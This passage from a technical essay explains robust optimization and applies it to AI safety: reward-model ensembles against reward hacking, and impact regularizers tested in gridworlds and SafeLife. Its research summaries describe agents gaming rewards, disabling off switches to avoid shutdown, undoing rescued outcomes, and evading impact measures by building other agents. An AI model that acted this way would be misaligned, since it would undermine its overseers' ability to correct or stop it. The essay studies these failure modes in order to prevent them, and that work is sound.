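Protecting the plans against errors of 0.1 percent, ten times larger than in the test, never worsened the objective by more than 1 percent. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, had called this small loss surprising. Presumably these programs have many plans that are nearly as good as the optimum and do not depend on cancellation.

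### How much error to plan for

Take a constraint that a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … must not exceed b, where each coefficient aⱼ may be off by as much as δⱼ. A robust plan has to satisfy it for every combination of errors in the uncertainty set. In practice this adds a margin to the left-hand side, much like a process engineer's back-off, except that the size of the margin depends on the plan. The shape of the set determines the formula:

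- Box (Soyster, 1973): every coefficient may take its worst value at once. The margin is the sum of all the δⱼ · |xⱼ|.
- Ellipsoid (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski): the errors may be large or numerous, but not both. The margin is θ times the square root of the sum of δⱼ² · xⱼ², where the user chooses θ.
- Budget (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004): at most Γ coefficients take their worst values. The margin is the sum of the Γ largest δⱼ · |xⱼ|.

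Suppose a constraint has 100 uncertain terms and each could be off by 1. The box requires a margin of 100. If the errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, they will almost never all have the same sign. An ellipsoid with θ = 3 requires a margin of 30, and the chance of breaking the constraint is at most e^(−θ²/2), or 1.1 percent. A budget of Γ = 30 also requires a margin of 30, and Bertsimas and Sim's bound on that chance, e^(−Γ²/(2n)) for n uncertain terms, is also 1.1 percent.

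A budget keeps a linear program linear, whereas an ellipsoid turns it into a conic quadratic program. Modern algorithms solve the two about equally fast, but linearity is a practical advantage when some variables must be whole numbers. Bertsimas and Sim called their paper *The Price of Robustness*, after the amount of the objective that a user gives up for protection. With a budget, the user can raise Γ one step at a time and see how much more of the objective is lost at each step.

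Ben-Tal and Nemirovski compared the box and the ellipsoid on an antenna made of 40 rings. The designer sets how strongly each ring's signal counts, and wants little sensitivity outside the intended directions. Real amplifiers cannot match the calculated settings exactly. The table gives the highest unwanted sensitivity in samples of 100 antennas with random errors, where the wanted signal should be between 0.9 and 1:

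| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust, ellipsoid | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
| Robust, box | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

The ordinary optimum is useless in practice. The robust designs have worse calculated performance, but they perform almost exactly as calculated, and the design based on the ellipsoid loses less than the one based on the box. The loss is still considerable here, since the unwanted sensitivity is more than three times that of a perfect antenna, which nobody can build.

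In another of their examples, a framework of bars that was optimal for one load became 17 times less rigid under a stray load only a hundredth as large. A robust design was just 0.2 percent less rigid than the optimal one under the main load, and it held up under stray loads a tenth as large as the main load.

### From an ellipsoid to a penalty on the decision

An ellipsoidal set has the same effect as a soft penalty. Let r be the list of estimated returns on some assets, w the list of shares invested in them, and e the list of errors, so that the true return is r · w + e · w. Suppose the uncertainty set contains every e whose length ‖e‖ (the square root of the sum of its squares) is at most κ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, e · w can never be lower than −‖e‖ · ‖w‖, and so never lower than −κ‖w‖. It reaches that value when e has length κ and points exactly opposite to w. The worst-case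 return is therefore:

r · w − κ · ‖w‖

This is the estimated return minus a penalty on the norm of the decision. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* that if some assets are more uncertain than others, each share is multiplied by its own uncertainty inside the norm. In the section on soft penalties, planners had to find a weight by trial. Here the weight, κ, is the largest error that the plan must withstand.

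Now suppose there are two assets with estimated returns of 9 and 7 percent. Without a penalty, all the money goes into the first. With κ in percentage points, the robust choice is:

| κ | First asset | Second asset | Return if the estimates are right | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 100% | 0% | 9.00% | 9% − κ |
| 3 | 77% | 23% | 8.53% | 6.13% |
| 4 | 69% | 31% | 8.38% | 5.35% |
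| 10 | 57% | 43% | 8.14% | 1.00% |

Moving a small amount of money from the first asset to the second costs 2 percentage points on that amount. Starting from the corner, the move also shortens w by the same amount, which saves κ percentage points. The corner therefore remains optimal until κ exceeds 2.

At κ = 4, the worst errors for the 69–31 split lower the first asset's return by 3.65 percentage points and the second's by 1.65. Both assets then return 5.35 percent, so moving money from one to the other gains nothing. The same kind of balance kept both crops on Howitt's farm.

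A box does not produce this balance. If each return may be 4 points too high, the worst cases are 5 and 3 percent, so the first asset still gets everything. With a budget of Γ = 1, only one of the two returns can be wrong. The best plan is an even split if the possible error is more than 2 points, and everything in the first asset if it is less. Both problems are still linear, so each has an optimum at a corner, but the budget adds new corners in the middle of the range.

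*Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* shows the same contrast with 150 shares. Expected returns rise from 15 to 20 percent across the shares, and risk rises with them. The ordinary optimum puts all the money in the last share, which is equally likely to lose 9 percent or gain 49. Soyster's box puts it all in the share with the best worst case, which here is the safest share and the one with the lowest expected return. The ellipsoid with θ = 1.5 divides the money equally among all the shares. In 3,600 simulated years, this portfolio returned 17.5 percent on average and never less than 11 percent.

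That result depends entirely on the shares varying independently. If all 150 had a bad year together, the diversified portfolio would lose about 2 percent, whereas the share chosen using the box would still gain almost 13 percent. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski point out that an ellipsoid with θ = 6 may contain none of the returns that can actually occur, even though the chance of doing worse than its margin allows is below one in ten million. The ellipsoid is a way to choose a margin when errors are independent, so it gives little assurance if they may not be.

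### A constraint that helps even when it is wrong

Fund managers often forbid short selling, so no portfolio weight can be negative. There are good reasons to think this constraint is wrong and that the portfolio with the lowest true risk would contain many short positions. Green and Hollifield (1992) argued this because most shares move with the market, and shorting the most sensitive ones cancels that common movement. Yet portfolios with the constraint often turn out less risky in practice. Jagannathan and Ma (2002) explain how both can be true in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*.

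Choosing a portfolio of 500 shares requires estimating about 125,000 variances and covariances from only about 900 months of returns. The minimum-variance portfolio tends to short the shares with the highest estimated covariances, which are the estimates most likely to be too high.

Jagannathan and Ma then prove that forbidding short sales is equivalent to correcting the estimates. If λᵢ is the shadow price of the no-short-sales constraint on share i, the constrained portfolio is also the unconstrained minimum-variance portfolio for a changed table of covariances:

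new covariance of i and j = estimated covariance − λᵢ − λⱼ

For example, suppose share A has a variance of 1, share B has a variance of 4, and their estimated covariance is 1.5. Without constraints, the minimum-variance portfolio holds 125 percent in A and −25 percent in B. If short sales are forbidden, all the money goes into A and the shadow price on B is 0.5. Lowering the covariance by 0.5, to 1.0, and B's variance by twice that, to 3, gives the same portfolio without any constraint.

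If the true covariance is 1.0, the short position raises the portfolio's variance from 1 to about 1.19, so forbidding it helps. If the true covariance is 1.5, the short position lowers the variance to 0.875, so forbidding it does harm. The constraint therefore helps when the estimation error it removes matters more than the mistake it introduces.

Their data follow this pattern. With the raw covariances of past returns, forbidding short sales helped so much that the portfolios did almost as well as those built with much more sophisticated estimates. The constraint slightly increased risk when used with the sophisticated estimates, which had less error to remove. Upper limits on each share added little once short sales were forbidden.

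This gives engineers another reason to add crude limits to a model. A suspiciously extreme value is some evidence of an error in the data, so capping the variable may help even if nothing justifies the particular limit chosen. But Howitt's objection to arbitrary caps still applies when the model is meant to predict what farmers will do.

### Agents that are unsure of their reward

For an agent, the uncertain data may be the reward itself. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that an agent should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as a definitive statement of it.

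The agent treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, assuming that the designer was likely to choose a reward that led to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. For each possible true reward, it estimates how much of that reward an agent following the written one would have earned in that environment, and uses the result to assign the candidate a probability. When the agent acts somewhere new, it plans cautiously over the candidates that remain plausible, for instance by maximizing the worst case among a sample of them.

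In their main example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target. The robot later meets lava, which the designer never considered. Since the training environment contained no lava, the written reward would have worked equally well there whether lava was harmless or disastrous. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava and goes around it. It would also go around a new kind of terrain that was perfectly safe, so here too the protection can reduce performance.

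In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) let the agent ask its user which features of the world it may change. The agent already knows that it may change some features and must not change others. It doesn't know whether it may change the rest, so it leaves them alone unless the user gives permission. It can ask about only a few features, so it has to choose its questions well.

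It does so by minimizing the largest possible regret, which is the value it could lose by not asking a better question. Suppose a robot could save 10 minutes by crossing a carpet, 6 by moving a chair or 3 by opening a door, and may ask about only one of them. If it asks about the carpet, its regret is at most 6 minutes, which happens if the user says no but would have let it move the chair. If it asks about the chair or the door, its regret could be 10, because the user might say no when the carpet was allowed, so it should ask about the carpet. This calculation doesn't require probabilities for the user's answers, just as an uncertainty set doesn't require them for the errors.

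### Several reward models at once

Robust optimization suits reward models because they are based on a limited number of human judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reward hacking as what can happen when developers estimate an objective from data and then optimize it. Because of the optimizer's curse, the highest-scoring answer among many is likely to be one that the reward model overrates, which fits the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

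A common defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores pessimistically. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, discuss three rules that Coste and colleagues had introduced: take the mean, take the lowest score, or take the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They show that all three follow from one robust problem. An imaginary opponent may shift the probabilities of the possible rewards towards low values, but pays β for every nat of KL divergence from the original distribution. The reward that survives is:

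−β · log(average of e^(−r/β))

The result approaches the mean reward as β grows, because the opponent can do less, and approaches the lowest reward as β shrinks to zero. If the rewards are normally distributed, the result is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

Suppose eight of ten models give an answer a score of 5 and the other two give it −1, while all ten give a duller answer a 3.

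| Rule | Suspect answer | Dull answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.80 | 3 |
| Robust, β = 10 | 3.48 | 3 |
| Robust, β = 2 | 1.86 | 3 |
| Robust, β = 0.5 | −0.20 | 3 |
| Lowest score | −1 | 3 |

The choice changes somewhere between β = 10 and β = 2. The bell-curve shortcut is close to the exact value at β = 10, but at β = 0.5 it gives −2.6, lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut for small ensembles, because the finer details of a distribution are hard to estimate from a few models. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71 percent.

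They also show that, in a standard Bayesian reading of this kind of training, averaging over the uncertain reward gives the variance term a plus sign. Uncertain answers therefore score higher than their mean reward, so the caution has to come from the imaginary opponent.

The paper is theoretical. For evidence, it reports that Coste and colleagues found less reward hacking with pessimistic rules, and that Eisenstein and colleagues found similar results but warned that the models in an ensemble can fail together. Taking the lowest score sometimes did worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

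Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, get a similar kind of pessimism from a single reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. On unusual answers the predictions are poor, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the score. They then have a language model with 3 billion parameters write up to 512 answers to each question and pick one. The table shows the percentage of correct picks at the best number of answers and then at 512:

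| Test | Reward score only | Prediction error only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The correction nearly removes the decline on GSM8K, whose training questions supplied the ordinary answers. On the other tests, the best rule was to ignore the reward score and choose the most ordinary-looking answer. This supports caution, but it also means that even slight optimization for the reward score was not worthwhile on those tests.

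### Errors that every model shares

Averaging works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If J models have errors of variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean has variance:

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

With ρ = 0.5, ten models are equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred to just under 2. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) starts from this formula and cites two 2025 studies that found correlated failures across large families of language models.

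They then prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the scores. Suppose every reward model gives one extra point to answers with a confident tone. The scores would be identical if the models were accurate and confident answers really were one point better. The models agree in both cases, so a rule that penalizes disagreement subtracts nothing. Conversely, models can disagree a great deal while their mean is accurate, if their separate errors cancel.

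Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions, the chosen answer can be overrated by an amount that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Adding models cannot reduce this growth below a floor set by the error they share. Detecting that shared error requires an outside measure of quality, such as a program that checks whether an answer is correct. A single extra judge is not enough, even if its mistakes are unrelated to the models', because its noise cannot be distinguished from an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab therefore suggest using two outside measures that work in different ways, so that their errors are also unrelated to each other.

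### Quantities without a coefficient

An uncertainty set protects a plan only against the errors it contains. On Howitt's farm, an economist could allow for very large errors in the returns on wheat and oats, and the optimizer would still drain the pond if some crop on that land made money in the worst case. The pond has no coefficient, so the uncertainty set can't include errors in its value. By contrast, the robot in *Inverse Reward Design* could recognize lava as a separate kind of terrain, and only the lava's value was unknown. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's robot likewise can ask about the carpet only if the carpet is on its list.

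Suppose the family does add the pond, but can say only that it is worth between $0 and $200 an acre. Robust optimization judges each plan by its worst case, and the worst case for keeping the pond is that it is worth nothing. Draining it would still earn $30, so the optimizer drains it.

The answer is different if the objective counts only changes from the present half acre. Draining the pond could then lose up to $100, so the robust plan is to keep it. The choice of baseline matters only because the pond's value is uncertain. If the value were known, the two objectives would always lead to the same plan, because they differ by an amount the farmer cannot affect.

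## Impact regularizers: penalties on changing the world

An impact regularizer penalizes an agent for how much it changes the world compared with some baseline. It is meant to protect things that nobody thought to list, much as the normal tissue objective does in radiotherapy.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe the common form. At each step, the agent's total reward is:

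task reward − β · d(current state; baseline state)

The baseline is the state of the world used for comparison. The deviation measure d expresses the difference from the baseline as a number, and β is the penalty weight.

They preferred a penalty to a constraint because some tasks require irreversible changes. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a rule against all irreversible changes would forbid it however much people wanted the omelette. With a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the broken eggs, while the reward for crossing a room a few seconds faster should not outweigh a broken vase.

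### A world where nobody turned the AI on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, developed an early version of the idea for very powerful systems. Their AI maximizes u − β · R, where u measures success at the task and R measures impact. The baseline is the world in which nobody managed to turn the AI on. The comparison only makes sense if that world is possible, so they suggest sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal.

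Any action moves some atoms, and the differences spread, so the two worlds will never match exactly. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world by a long list of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one possible set of values for the whole list, the penalty is:

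R = the largest difference, over all V, between P(V | AI on) and P(V | AI off)

The quantities don't have to matter to people. If the penalty covers millions or billions of them, the AI should be unable to gain great power without disturbing some. An AI that already controlled the world could set them all to their expected values, so the penalty has to stop it before it gains that control.

Using probabilities avoids penalizing unpredictable accidents. If the AI serves a voter apricots for breakfast, the voter's changed mood could decide a very close election. That effect is large, but it should not count as high impact because nobody could have predicted it. The KL divergence would not work as the measure here because it would be infinite, since "the AI is on" is certain in one case and impossible in the other.

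Armstrong and Levinstein also put an upper limit on u, so that no success at the task can outweigh an enormous impact. To choose β, a designer could start with a very high value, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. They warn that a million reductions might have no effect and the next might skip the safe range entirely. A safe range may not exist, because news that an AI had done anything could affect economic policy or the future of AI research.

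They propose some ways to get useful work out of such an AI anyway. Suppose people need to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One AI calculates the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical, and each AI's objective covers only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so supplying the correct coordinate has little impact. Both AIs are in fact running, so the laser hits. This works only if neither AI can find out that the other is on.

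### Counting the states an agent can still reach

Krakovna and colleagues wanted a measure that an agent could compute. Earlier methods had penalized an agent for losing the ability to return to its starting state. Once it has lost that ability the penalty is at its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues instead count how many states the agent can no longer reach. Their measure, relative reachability, is:

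d = the average, over all states x, of max(reach(baseline; x) − reach(current; x), 0)

Here reach(s; x) is 1 if the agent can eventually get from s to x, and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version falls below 1 when the trip takes longer, so it also penalizes delays.)

Suppose a room has five positions for a robot and a vase that is either whole or broken, which makes ten states. Breaking the vase makes the five states with a whole vase unreachable, so d is 0.5. If the shortcut through the vase saves time worth 0.3, the robot breaks the vase whenever 0.3 is more than 0.5 · β, or when β is below 0.6. If the shortcut is ten times as valuable, the threshold rises to 6, so a β of 1 protects the vase in the first case but not in the second.

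More vases make the result stranger. Each broken vase halves the number of states the robot can still reach, so the first costs 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. With β = 1 and a saving of 0.3 for each vase, the totals are:

| Vases broken | Time saved | Share of states lost | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.875 | +0.025 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.999 | +2.001 |

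The robot walks around one or two vases, but if three are in its way, it breaks them all. The time saved grows steadily with each vase broken while the penalty levels off, so the net score is convex and is highest when the robot breaks either none of the vases or all of them. Here the penalty produces a corner solution instead of preventing one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more heavily than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, but then someone has to judge what matters.

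### Three baselines and their failures

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. To test it, Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid with a conveyor belt carrying a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent only has to walk to a goal, which takes equally long whether or not it touches the dish. Once the person eats the sushi, every state that contains it becomes unreachable, and the agent is penalized even though it did nothing. To avoid this, it takes the sushi off the belt. On a scale where 1 is desired behaviour and 0 is undesired, agents penalized for lost reachability from the starting state scored 0. An agent without a penalty scored 0.8, so the penalty caused the harm.

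The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. The baseline causes a problem when the belt carries a vase that will break at the end and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. In the experiment, agents with the discounted form of relative reachability did this and scored 0.

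The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the agent has lifted the vase off, the intact vase is part of the baseline and adds no further penalty. Each change is therefore penalized once, as the calculation with ten states assumed. Under the inaction baseline, the robot would incur a penalty of 0.5 · β at every remaining step, so with ten steps left, the threshold would fall from 0.6 to 0.06.

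Comparing outcomes one step after an action misses delayed damage, such as when an agent drops a vase from a tall building and it has not yet landed. The agent therefore has to simulate what would happen if it did nothing further, both after its action and after skipping it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, show that this creates another problem. In their example, an agent has to leave a house to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation predicts the broken vase as soon as the agent opens the door, so the penalty applies then. After that, the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

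Each baseline fails one of the three tests:

| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt | Open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the food away | saves the vase | closes the door |
| Inaction | leaves the food | saves the vase, then puts it back | closes the door |
| Stepwise inaction | leaves the food | saves the vase | leaves it open |

Closing the door and putting the vase back both undo an earlier action. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish them by noting that the agent's task was to save the vase, whereas it opened the door only to get to the shop. They recommend the inaction baseline, with a task reward that continues as long as the task stays completed, so that the agent would lose reward by putting the vase back.

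### Keeping other goals within reach

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) expect that designers will get the reward wrong and correct it later. Correcting it doesn't help if the agent has already broken the factory's equipment, so the agent should preserve its ability to pursue the right goal even before anyone has told it what that goal is. They argue that this is possible because an action that reduces the agent's ability to pursue one goal often reduces its ability to pursue others. For example, spilled paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, probably including the right one.

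Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent then maximizes:

task reward − β · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The division makes the penalty independent of the scale of the auxiliary rewards. Relative reachability is a special case in which each state is its own auxiliary goal, except that it penalizes only losses. Attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains, to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that has been shut down can't achieve any goal, so avoiding shutdown raises all its auxiliary values, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't apply. But as Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018, penalizing gains can also discourage the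 agent from making improvements that people want.

Turner and colleagues tested the design in five small grids. The full version, which simulated nine steps ahead with a perfect model, passed every test. When they changed one design choice at a time, each variant failed where expected. With the starting-state baseline, the agent stopped a pallet that was on its way to a person. With the inaction baseline, it put the rescued vase back on the belt, and with a penalty on losses only, it disabled the off switch. Relative reachability in its original form failed the vase and switch tests, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass if it used their baseline and also penalized gains.

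They used 30 random auxiliary goals by default, but five were enough to prevent the side effects in their tests. This supports the claim that abilities go together, at least in a grid with few things to do. Reaching the goal ended the episode, and the agent could achieve no auxiliary goals after that, so the penalty counted finishing as a total loss of ability. The net reward for finishing was therefore 1 − β, where β is the penalty weight, and no agent with β above 1 ever finished.

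Krakovna and colleagues took a similar idea further in 2020. They reasoned that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. If the agent breaks a vase now, it can't put flowers in it tomorrow. They therefore replaced the penalty with a bonus for being able to complete possible future tasks. A task that the agent could finish in N steps has value γᴺ, where γ is the discount factor, and the bonus is β times the average value over all possible tasks.

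On its own, this bonus gives the agent a reason to take the sushi, since some future tasks might involve sushi. They fixed this by comparing the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing since the start and would need N′ steps. The value becomes:

γ to the power of the larger of N and N′

If the idle agent would need four steps and the real one only two, the real one gets only the bonus for four, so it gains nothing by making future tasks easier than they would have been. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, if nothing in the environment is random, doing nothing earns the largest possible bonus, so the agent has no reason to interfere except to do its task. In that case, the bonus also gives the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

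Randomness complicates this. If a person who walks into the room has a 10 percent chance of knocking over the vase, the agent should let that happen but still avoid breaking the vase when the person doesn't. To do this, it would have to compare its actions with inaction under the same chance events. Krakovna and colleagues could not say how to do that outside a simulator.

### From small grids to SafeLife

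The 2020 experiments show how well the method worked and how hard it was to scale up. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode. In the last three grids, the agent has to get past boxes without pushing them where it can't retrieve them.

| Method | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward for reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
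| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, neural network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding reversibility failed whenever the task was irreversible, because the agent had already lost the reward and faced no further penalty for anything else it did. The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network could handle that grid but still caused about a third as many side effects as an agent without a penalty.

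The two Krakovna papers also used different methods to choose β. The 2018 paper used the value with the best true performance, which a real designer couldn't measure. The 2020 paper used the highest value at which the agent still completed its task, which for the neural network meant earning at least 90 percent of the reward. A designer could find that value without knowing what the side effects were.

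*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test and concluded that the existing impact measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. An agent moves among the cells and earns reward for building or removing patterns. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells, which don't affect its reward, differ from how they would have developed without the agent.

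Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. A random goal over such a large grid would have been too hard to learn, so they trained a network to compress each view of the grid into a single number and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. They compared the result with the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty:

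| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |

They also tested a cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state. It prevented side effects at least as well on the tasks where little moved, but the agent earned less reward. On the task with random new cells, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing, because cells kept changing whatever it did.

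Turner and colleagues were surprised that one auxiliary goal could do this much. Their results with four and eight goals also surprised them, since more goals had meant fewer side effects in the small grids. They tuned the settings on the easiest building task, where the penalty also did best. Raising the final penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher weights it stopped moving. Damage to green cells is also a convenient kind of side effect, since the agent can cause it only by changing the grid that it sees.

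### Problems these experiments left open

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans thought that the early results were promising but that each of the three parts still had unsolved problems.

Doing nothing may be disastrous. For an agent driving on a motorway, the inaction baseline is a crash. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed that such an agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. The two groups disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy, while Krakovna and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, want it to represent whatever happens by default, good or bad, so that the agent is penalized only for what it causes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise observes that the side-effects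 literature uses baselines to measure impact, not to judge how well an agent performs. For a driver, though, using the default outcome as the baseline is hard to defend, since a penalty that measures distance from a crash has little to do with driving safely.

Lindner and colleagues also doubt that continuing to reward an agent after it finishes a task will stop it from undoing its good work. A reward large enough to do that may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects. Many tasks don't have a clear end, and an agent that keeps collecting reward after finishing has a reason to resist shutdown. They suggest instead using a causal model to identify the consequences of the finished task, and forbidding the agent from undoing those consequences only.

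Another problem gets worse as agents improve. In a chaotic environment, almost any action changes the details of next month's weather. An agent that can predict such changes will find that everything it does has a large impact, so it either does nothing or needs a β too low to prevent real harm. A coarser description of the world helps somewhat, but a capable agent may change that description to make better predictions.

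Impact measures also do not distinguish good changes from bad ones. In Lindner and colleagues' example, an AI runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. One reaction produces a small amount of toxic waste and another produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen. The AI chooses the toxic reaction unless β is high enough to close the plant. Unlike extra radiation, extra waste is not always worse, so the designer would have to weight it by toxicity, and that requires knowing which chemicals are harmful.

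The 2023 review *Low impact agency* found many theoretical and practical problems even in defining low impact. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that an agent that can build another agent can get around any impact measure that uses the stepwise baseline.

### Penalties for language-model agents

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) described impact measures as still limited to fairly simple settings such as gridworlds. The measures require someone to observe the state of the environment, but nobody can fully observe the environment of an agent on the open internet.

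*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) avoids this requirement by replacing the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be anything that scores actions. The penalty is the sum, over all overseers, of how much an action's score differs from that of a cautious default action. The overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do, and nobody has to calculate which states remain reachable.

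They also adjust β while the agent is working. After each action, someone or something measures the loss, a number from 0 to 1, and the weight changes by:

β ← β + η · (loss − target rate)

This is dual ascent again, with the rate of bad outcomes as the limited quantity. The long-run average loss ends up at or below the target, whatever situations arise. The proof uses a general form of the vase threshold, which was 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Each action's ratio is its advantage over the default divided by its penalty. Once β is above the largest of these ratios, the agent always chooses the default, which the method assumes to be harmless.

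In their main test, an agent wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems, with a different level of effort for each patch. The researchers deliberately made the most thorough patch unsafe about half the time. They scored each patch with ten calls to a weaker model and used the lowest-effort patch as the default.

| Rule | Unsafe patches chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
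| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method hit its targets well, but with a target of 5 percent, it solved only 2.3 percentage points more problems than always choosing the default. It also needs at least a rough measure of the true loss soon after each action, which Overman and Bayati acknowledge makes it a poor fit for very rare catastrophes. The controller becomes more cautious after each failure, so it can't help if the first failure is catastrophic.

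Other recent methods keep parts of the older designs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalizes only changes for the worse. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes an action when an individual ends up worse off than they would have under a milder alternative, such as a less severe medical treatment. Designers rank the actions beforehand, so the baseline is a specific alternative instead of inaction.

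Listing forbidden acts is often simpler. *RLVP* (2026) trains language-model agents with a penalty for breaking stated rules, such as checking a precondition before acting or not repeating a request someone has just refused. Violations fell almost to zero, and the agents still completed their tasks. This is probably the better method when a program can check the rules, but it does not protect anything the rules leave out.

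### How the parts compare with the engineers' devices

The parts of an impact regularizer have rough counterparts in engineering. Lindner and colleagues make the first comparison, between β and a Lagrange multiplier. The others are interpretations.

β is a penalty weight, and in the best case it equals the shadow price of some limit on impact. The right value therefore depends on how much the task is worth. When the shortcut became ten times as valuable, the weight needed to protect the vase rose tenfold too. A process engineer can estimate a shadow price from a model of the plant, but the designer of a general-purpose robot doesn't know what shortcuts it will find.

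The baseline resembles the centre of a trust region, since both are used to measure how far the optimizer has moved. A starting-state baseline stays fixed, like the reference model in training from human feedback, while a stepwise baseline moves with the agent. But a trust-region algorithm moves its centre only if the step passes an acceptance test, whereas the stepwise baseline moves even after a bad step. Once the agent has broken the vase, the next baseline includes the broken vase. An impact penalty also has no radius, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for a step of any size.

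The auxiliary goals resemble an uncertainty set, because each is a guess at what people might turn out to want. Robust optimization protects against the worst case in the set, whereas attainable utility preservation averages over it. If an action destroys the agent's ability to achieve one of 30 equally valuable goals and leaves the other 29 alone, the penalty is only β/30. Turner and colleagues say they don't assume anyone can specify a reasonable set of possible rewards. They rely on random goals being similar enough to the right one. Their method might therefore protect things outside the set, which robust optimization doesn't attempt, but it doesn't guarantee that protection.

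### What a hard limit would change

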